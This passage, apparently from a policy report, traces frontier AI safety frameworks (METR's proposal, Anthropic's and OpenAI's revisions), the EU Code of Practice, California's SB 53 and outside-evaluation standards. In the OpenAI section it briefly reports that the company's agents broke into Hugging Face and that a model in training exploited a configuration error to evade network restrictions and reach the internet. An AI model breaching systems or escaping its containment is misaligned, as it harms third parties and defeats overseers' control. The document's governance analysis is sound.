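Every company reserved a way to revise its policy, but four (Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI) gave no condition for halting development. METR recorded only whether a policy contained each part, not how good it was. The policies also address different dangers. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common, but Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and Cohere's list includes discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are very different from the catastrophes METR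 had in mind.

If testers don't try hard enough to elicit a model's abilities, the model may fail a test it could have passed, and the company will underestimate the danger. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. In a 2024 entry, it acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of tests had also finished three days late. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

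### One threshold in two policies

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI models that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The comparison below uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
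| What they can then do | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| How much help counts | The model can "significantly help" | The model gives "meaningful" assistance that enables them |
| Compared with what | Not stated for this threshold | Tools available in 2021 |
| What the company does | Keeps up its existing protections or improves them | Deploys only after safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

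The two companies are worried about the same kind of person. Suppose that in Larkspur's trial, 10% of the volunteers without the model complete the laboratory task and 20% of those with it do. The model has doubled the success rate, but four out of five users still fail. Neither text settles whether that help is significant or meaningful, so the company's own staff would decide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision on risk to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds.

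Under OpenAI's 2021 baseline, Larkspur could not argue that its chatbot adds little because a rival's chatbot already gives the same help, since no such chatbot existed in 2021. Anthropic uses a similar baseline, the best AI models of 2023, for its higher threshold on novel weapons.

Anthropic added safeguards before it knew whether a model had crossed the threshold that required them. From October 2024, its policy required a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. In May 2025 it could no longer make that case for biological weapons, so it activated stricter protections known as ASL-3. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When it announced version 3 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that an extensive laboratory trial it had supported produced ambiguous results, and that more powerful models are available by the time such studies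 finish.

### Why the idea spread

Very few people wrote the proposal. METR credited Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of its intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. The proposal gave companies a template that their legal or policy teams could adapt. Politicians were also receptive, and by the time METR's page appeared, a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had discussed responsible scaling in public.

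Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published the general idea. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging the other two. The timing is consistent with this, but METR had been consulting several parties, so all three companies may have been responding to the same advice and political interest.

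Governments then set a deadline through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments included a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the month of the Paris summit. The timing suggests that the deadline made a difference, as with the journal editors' deadline for registering trials.

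In METR's latest count, from December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. All the leading American developers had published a policy, but none of the three Chinese signatories had, even though executives of Zhipu had signed the Beijing red lines. Later counts will be harder to interpret because California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and the EU's Code of Practice asks for one.

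In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he helped METR develop and pitch responsible scaling policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted one, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. He then led the rewrite of its policy. Haas had government posts in mind, but Karnofsky's post was at a company that the experts had hoped to influence. The job gave him more say over the policy's text but also made him an employee of a firm with commercial interests in it.

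### Did the companies write their own rule?

On a less flattering account, the companies shaped the norm to suit themselves. They helped develop it, they choose their own thresholds and run most of the tests, and they can change their policies whenever they like. Critics said early on that the name "responsible scaling" assumed scaling would go ahead. The essay *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" as one alternative name. It also quoted Oliver Habryka, who complained that supporters were conflating METR's ideal policy with the only existing one, Anthropic's.

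Karnofsky partly confirms this account. He says he had expected companies to know what was achievable and to push back on anything that wasn't. He also says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal and that he looks for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", priorities that shaped what he wrote.

The work the policy required of Anthropic suggests that it did not merely suit the company. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, sales staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and outside partners that host the models had to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes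 Anthropic would not have become so resistant to misuse of this kind without something like the policy. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort, and thinks a similar push to prevent theft of the model weights may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security.

This is an insider's account of his own project, though including the doubts makes it more convincing. The evidence suggests that METR supplied the structure and persuaded companies to accept it, while the companies decided how demanding each part would be and kept the power to revise it. How much the norm restrains a company therefore depends on what the company does when following it starts to harm the company's interests.

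### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI rewrote its framework for the first time in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the new version focused more sharply on the most important risks and set stronger requirements for reducing them. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. It no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI said did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that unconvincing. The first version had included a critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and he argued that OpenAI should still watch for such a model even though a wider response from society was also needed.

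The revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributes to competitive pressure. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. METR's exception had required the developer to admit nearly the opposite, that its own work was no longer safe. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new version is better organised and praises its attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. But it concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment, because OpenAI rarely said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

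OpenAI's framework defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model at that level needs safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out this level of capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first model to do so.

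In between, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, because much of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. It had paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also required new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

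This is the clearest public case of a threshold in one of these policies stopping work at a leading developer, though it is impossible to say whether the threshold would have been enough by itself. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face shortly before, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for the changes. The framework had also failed to catch the model responsible for the break-in. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

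Another halt followed in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get around its network restrictions and reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI paused in response to the incident and didn't need a capability threshold to trigger the decision.

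It is also unclear who now runs the assessments. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted in an update that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic's version 3

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy was close to METR's ideal on paper. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company had already weakened the policy in smaller ways. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching that level. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring that standard's security to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders, arguing that such thefts added little to the risks.

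Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. In place of the general promise to hold back, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It grades itself on the goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

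Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay apply only to models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. In the more likely case, where rivals are close behind and some are careless, it promises no delay, although it says it might pause anyway.

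Anthropic gave three main reasons for changing its policy. First, its tests could not show that the risk was either low or high, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity", so crossing a threshold did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, US policy had shifted from regulation towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to build the protections that the old policy implied for future models. The research organisation RAND had concluded that it was not currently possible to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

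Another reason Karnofsky gave was the great pressure he felt to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required it to stop, at enormous commercial cost. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Still, attaching severe consequences to a threshold can bias the assessment of whether a model has crossed it, at least when the company that would face those consequences also makes the assessment. One remedy is to remove the consequences. Another is to let an outsider decide, which Anthropic favours for the industry as a whole.

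In its paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomed the roadmap and risk reports but observed that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. GovAI feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it thought honesty about constraints was better than promises a company would not keep.

Karnofsky responded to such fears by arguing that the promises had little value to begin with, since he did not believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly. Six months later, OpenAI did pause some of its work after reaching a threshold. The pauses lasted weeks, so they hardly refute him, but they show that a company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI later said its September halt had "a real competitive cost".

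### What is left of METR's terms

All five of METR's components are still recognisable at both companies, and outside scrutiny has grown in some respects. About once a year, Anthropic now has a third party review whether it followed its own procedures. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. Otherwise, Anthropic must seek a full review only if a report covers a model above the research-automation threshold and its public version omits important information.

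Almost no company safety policy still uses autonomous replication, METR's own speciality, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its autonomous replication threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would prompt more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer trigger them automatically, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify them. Among the policies METR compared in 2025, only that of Magic, a small coding company, listed autonomous replication as a separate threat, though other companies cover parts of it under autonomy or loss of control.

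The pause has changed more. Under METR's proposal, a developer with inadequate protections would stop unless it invoked the exception and admitted the danger, whereas under Anthropic's current policy, the company continues unless one of two unusual situations arises. The policy keeps some of the proposal's conditions for continuing. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead by pointing to its rivals, it must publish that reasoning and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Both its board and the Trust must also approve.

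METR said in 2023 that voluntary policies would not be enough, and Anthropic and OpenAI now say much the same. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI asked for shared thresholds that no developer could cross without first showing adequate safeguards, so that careful companies would not fall behind. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would find a perplexity score harder to dispute than a judgement about "meaningful" help with a weapon. But METR tied each threshold to a particular danger so that a developer would know which protection it needed. Larkspur cannot work out from a general score whether to guard against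 a virus or a cyberattack.

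## Expert-drafted codes that laws refer to

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety policies, and both have since loosened them. A law can limit that freedom without containing technical rules of its own, by giving legal weight to something experts have written. This can happen in four ways:

- A law names a code as one way to comply. The EU's AI Act does this with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
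- A law requires companies to publish a safety protocol and follow it, as California's SB 53 does.
- A legislature turns parts of a commissioned expert report into a statute. SB 53 came about in this way too.
- A court treats expert guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

The EU's experts had the most control over the wording because they drafted the text that regulators now use. California's legislators accepted much of their experts' advice on transparency but did not require outside assessment.

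### Drafting the EU Code

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but says little about how. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose AI late in the negotiations, and that the usual standards process could not have supplied the details in time. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) says the standards bodies may need up to three years. The Act provided for a code of practice to supply the missing details.

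The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI, chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code of practice for them. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests), and gender and geographic balance. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. Rishi Bommasani, who proposed using NeurIPS to settle technical disputes, worked on transparency and copyright.

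The process had nearly 1,000 participants. The drafters received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to their first draft and 336 to their second. They also held workshops for the developers. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

One long dispute was over which risks companies must assess. The second draft separated systemic risks from "additional" ones, such as threats to fundamental rights, which companies only had to consider. The third draft weakened the wording further. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

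The final Code dropped the optional list. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a set process for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome this as the end of the hierarchy, but the four named risks still get stricter treatment. A company must define measurable tiers of capability for each of them, but may use other criteria for the remaining risks if tiers aren't suitable.

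### What the safety chapter asks

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text, which contains ten commitments. If Larkspur, the invented company, signed, it would first write a framework much like the safety policies companies already publish. Before releasing a model, it would identify the risks, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk was acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If the risk wasn't acceptable, Larkspur would have to hold the model back or add safeguards, then repeat the assessment. It would have until the release date to send the AI Office a report justifying its decision, or up to 15 business days longer if it supplied an interim report.

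This is close to the pause METR proposed in 2023, and the chapter has no equivalent of METR's exception for developers with careless rivals. But Larkspur may set its own limit on acceptable risk if it can justify that limit. Torchio and Goodgeri also object that the AI Office may learn of a dangerous new ability only when the model goes on sale.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are more precise. Larkspur would have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

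Elsewhere the text leaves room for interpretation. Its glossary defines "best practice" as what developers themselves accept as best, and "state of the art" only as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Companies' existing practices therefore help set the standard by which the AI Office judges them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly thought the third draft of the Code would be useful for compliance but would do little to raise standards, because it drew largely on what companies already did or had promised.

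### How the rule on outside testing changed

The first draft, in November 2024, asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or suitable third parties, The Decoder reported. The third draft, in March 2025, called for independent external risk assessments before release unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe".

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional. It argued that the Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, that there are few qualified assessors and that there is no agreed way to tell whether an outside test is valid. It proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment only if a model posed additional risks, its developer lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was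 available.

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) compared internal testing to letting companies write and grade their own exams, and noted that EU law requires outside assessment even for syringes and boilers. They wanted outside assessment to be the default, with an exemption only for a developer that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. They saw the shortage of assessors as a reason for the rule, because guaranteed demand would bring new organisations into the market.

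The final Code keeps outside testing as the default, with two exemptions. The first covers a model about as safe as a reference model. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The second covers a developer that searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator, and the Code suggests searching through a public call lasting 20 business days. That matches Soder and Oueslati's four weeks, but it does not prove that they caused the provision. The third draft already made outside assessment the default, and other groups were also lobbying for it.

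However, the final wording narrowed outside evaluators' task. The third draft called for "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", and the final text requires only the evaluations. An outside evaluator may therefore test Larkspur's model without reviewing how Larkspur manages risk, a review that Soder and Oueslati considered part of the job.

The Code shows clearer signs of influence from *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper addressed to the Code's drafters among others. The paper proposed four qualities for a good evaluation: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The final Code requires the first three, and its definition of internal validity resembles the paper's, including the phrases "in the evaluation setting" and "methodological shortcomings". These are standard scientific ideas,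 but the shared wording makes coincidence less likely. The Code does not require portability, which would let different organisations run the same test easily.

The lobbying submission had mixed results on other points.

| Provision | Request | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Early assessment of each model's risk plans, four weeks after notifying the AI Office | Remove it | Removed; companies still review their overall framework, normally every year |
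| Prescribed qualifications for internal testers | Make them optional | Kept as indicative examples, with work experience as an alternative to a PhD |
| Reporting of near misses | Make it voluntary | Included in incident reports where connected to a serious incident |
| Harmful manipulation as a named risk | Make it optional | Kept as mandatory |

The drafters also heard from hundreds of others, but industry had unusual opportunities to persuade them. Torchio and Goodgeri cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had privileged access to Commission meetings and dedicated workshops. American officials also tried to influence the text, and participants said the Commission became less open around the time of the third draft.

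The separate commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers also disappeared, and non-retaliation now appears only among the examples of a healthy risk culture. Lobbying may not be the only reason, as the chairs of the safety chapter mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in a statement on publication day. They also asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

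OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. The European Commission lists xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only, so xAI has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

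Kaplan's complaint resembles the lobbyists' objection to outside testing, and the answer to both is that the Code is voluntary. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. A signatory can point to the Code instead, although according to the third draft, following it would not conclusively prove compliance.

According to Torchio and Goodgeri, the AI Office also announced that signatories would get a one-year grace period for models released after 2 August 2025 and more lenient treatment in future proceedings and fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a modest reduction could save a large developer a lot of money.

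The Code may also affect practice outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. CSET thought the chapter's minimum practices might shape expectations elsewhere.

### The EU's scientific panel

The Act also gives independent experts a formal way to prompt an investigation. Its scientific panel of up to 60 members advises the AI Office and helps develop methods for evaluating models. Members must be independent of AI developers.

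The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. If the evidence warrants it, the Commission can require safeguards or have the model withdrawn from the market. The Commission can also demand information from a developer at the panel's request.

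The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but the panel still has a more direct route to enforcement than the UN Panel, which can only publish its findings.

The panel's advice can also reach companies through the Code, because signatories must consider relevant information from the panel when they identify risks. Paskov and colleagues suggested that the panel could house a taskforce to keep evaluation standards current.

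### California's working group and SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols and annual audits for the largest models. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on what to do instead. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took no position on any particular bill. Bommasani, one of the EU Code's drafters, was a lead writer of the report.

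Within a month of the working group's report, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, expanded SB 53, a bill that had until then covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added transparency and incident-reporting requirements, citing the report. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Working group's advice | What SB 53 does |
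|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices, security and testing before release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Disclose how developers acquire training data and how their models affect society | Left out |
| Encourage third-party risk assessment and protect good-faith researchers from legal action | Developers describe their use of outside assessors but need not have any; no protection for researchers |
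| Protect whistleblowers, and consider covering contractors | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Set up a system for reporting harmful events | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Use thresholds that can adapt and do not rest on compute alone | Combines 10²⁶ training operations with annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties; a state department recommends updates each year |

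There is better evidence of influence for this report than for most expert reports, because Wiener rewrote the bill just after it came out and gave the report as his reason. But SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so Wiener did not get those ideas from the working group. The report probably helped more by showing which of them Newsom would accept.

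The July version of Wiener's bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before the final vote.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, which gives expert protocols another way to influence what companies do.

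Under the law, a company can replace a strict framework with a looser one, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February 2026, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies also have a reason to commit to less because they can be fined for breaking their commitments.

### Proposals for independent verification

Unlike SB 53, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would have an outsider judge whether a company's framework is good enough. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of outside check.

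A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit of its compliance. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, and would have access to unredacted records at any time.

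If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. A private expert body could therefore start the process of halting a model, but an official would make the decision.

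Fathom, a group that campaigns for such bodies, argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, whereas tests written into a statute would go out of date. But verifiers could also compete for developers' business by being lenient. The bill's safeguards include government licensing and an annual report to Congress on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

The verifiers would also have to make a judgement that depends on values as well as evidence. The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A biologist might estimate how much a model helps someone build a weapon, but expertise alone is not enough to decide how to weigh that danger against faster drug research.

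LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. If it passed, California could not bring back the audit clause it dropped. The state had already considered another form of outside checking in SB 813, a 2025 bill that would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. SB 813 did not become law that year.

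### Expert guidance in court

Expert guidance may be used in a lawsuit even if the developer never agreed to follow it. Someone who sues for negligence must show, among other things, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Statutes seldom define reasonable care for a new technology, so lawyers rely on evidence of what careful people in the same trade do. That evidence can include codes written by professional bodies.

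Courts give this evidence different weight. In England, the 1957 case *Bolam* established that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, though judges can now reject an opinion that has no logical basis. American courts generally treat an industry's customs as evidence that a jury may reject. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a necessary precaution.

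Hand later expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose another month of outside testing would cost Larkspur $5 million and remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million, so skipping the tests would be careless. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $1 million, and Larkspur could reasonably skip them. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart, so a court would have good reason to look at expert practice instead.

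Even if Larkspur had never signed the EU Code, an injured person could point out that it gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Larkspur could reply that few of its rivals allow that long. Guidance can also protect a company, because following a respected code is evidence of care. The Code seems to have been written with lawsuits in mind, since its recitals say that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

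Negligence law can apply to companies that avoid every voluntary scheme, but usually only after someone has been hurt. The injured person must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, which is especially hard if the developer holds most of the records.

### Democratic control over the drafters

Critics object that unelected experts are making rules for everyone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the AI Act as the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world, but says that the standards bodies turning terms such as fairness into technical specifications lack that authority. The Code raises a similar problem because no elected body voted on its text. Torchio and Goodgeri point out that no EU law governs how such codes are drafted, so the Commission had wide discretion over the process. The choice of which four risks every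 company must assess was partly political, as was the decision at Asilomar to discuss only biohazards.

Defenders of the process can reply that Parliament and national governments wrote the mandate into the Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) notes that the Commission and member states still had to assess and approve the final Code. If the Code had been late or inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead, according to Slaughter and May. In their publication-day statement, the drafters asked for regular reviews, more staff and a narrower definition of which models the rules cover, but only the Commission or other EU institutions could grant those requests.

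This reply is stronger for California than for the EU. California's legislators could remove a clause they disliked, as they did with the audits. In Europe, the Commission and representatives of national governments had the power to reject the Code, while the members of Parliament who objected to the third draft could only write a letter. Rejecting the text would also have been awkward because it arrived about three weeks before the developers' duties began to apply. Torchio and Goodgeri recommend official procedures for drafting future codes that are more open and represent the interests involved more fairly. These procedures would not give Parliament a vote, but they would make it easier to see who had asked for each change.

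## The terms and independence of outside evaluation

An outside evaluator can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, so the two sides must first negotiate which version of the model the evaluator will test and for how long, what internal records it may read, and who decides what it publishes. Evaluators have begun to write common terms for these negotiations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025, and in September 2026 it added five conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since announced such arrangements, on terms that meet some of the conditions but not others. The companies still choose their evaluators and can keep much of the evidence from the public.

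### How the terms affect the result

According to NPR, some evaluations measure what an AI system can do, some look for bad behaviour, and others assess a company's safety procedures. Each kind needs different access. At Larkspur, the invented company, a biologist could learn something about what the chatbot knows just by asking it questions. She would need a version without its trained refusals to find out what it would tell someone who had got past its safeguards. She would need to read internal messages and talk to staff to find out whether Larkspur follows its own safety policy. Evaluators usually get limited access, little technical information and little time, and a test that finds nothing under those conditions is weak evidence that a model is safe.

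Test settings also affect the score. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the result in its safety document for the model. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI lowered the score from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had been able to search the web in the original run, while the models it was compared with had not, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Readers could not have detected this difference from the score alone.

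Evaluators can guard against this by publishing their methods along with their results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that they report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error. It also recommends withholding details that could help someone misuse a model or that would spoil the test for later use. A company may also want information withheld to protect its trade secrets, and most of the disputes in 2026 have been about that.

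Good terms do not solve every problem with outside evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the particular settings of the test. An evaluator would have this problem even with unlimited access to Larkspur.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that an evaluator fills in and publishes with its findings, so readers can see which conditions the evaluation met. The standard treats some threats to independence more severely than others.

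Control by the company under test is the most serious threat to an evaluator's independence. Under section 2.2, the company must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest clearly, such as a competitor of the company owning shares in the evaluator. One checklist question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

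A laboratory owned by Larkspur would fail the standard if it repeated Larkspur's trial, but one that was a tenth owned by Larkspur's main rival could repeat the trial as long as it told readers about the stake. Disclosure is easier to comply with than a ban, but it leaves readers to judge how much the tie matters, and most of them have no way to.

The early users of AEF-1 are evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum lists Transluce's evaluation of how models respond to people with mental health problems, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, and SecureBio's published principles. No developer has to accept the standard. An evaluator can cite it in a negotiation, but a company that dislikes the terms can look for a less demanding evaluator, unless its rivals and customers have come to expect those terms.

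### How other standards differ

The 2025 report of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a process in which a company's internal teams first assess what a model can do and then assess its safeguards. Outsiders can support either stage by confirming the company's results, adding independent methods or supplying expertise the company lacks. The report recommends this support "where appropriate", which lets the developer decide when to use it. A company could follow the report closely and still hire an evaluator that gets most of its income from that company.

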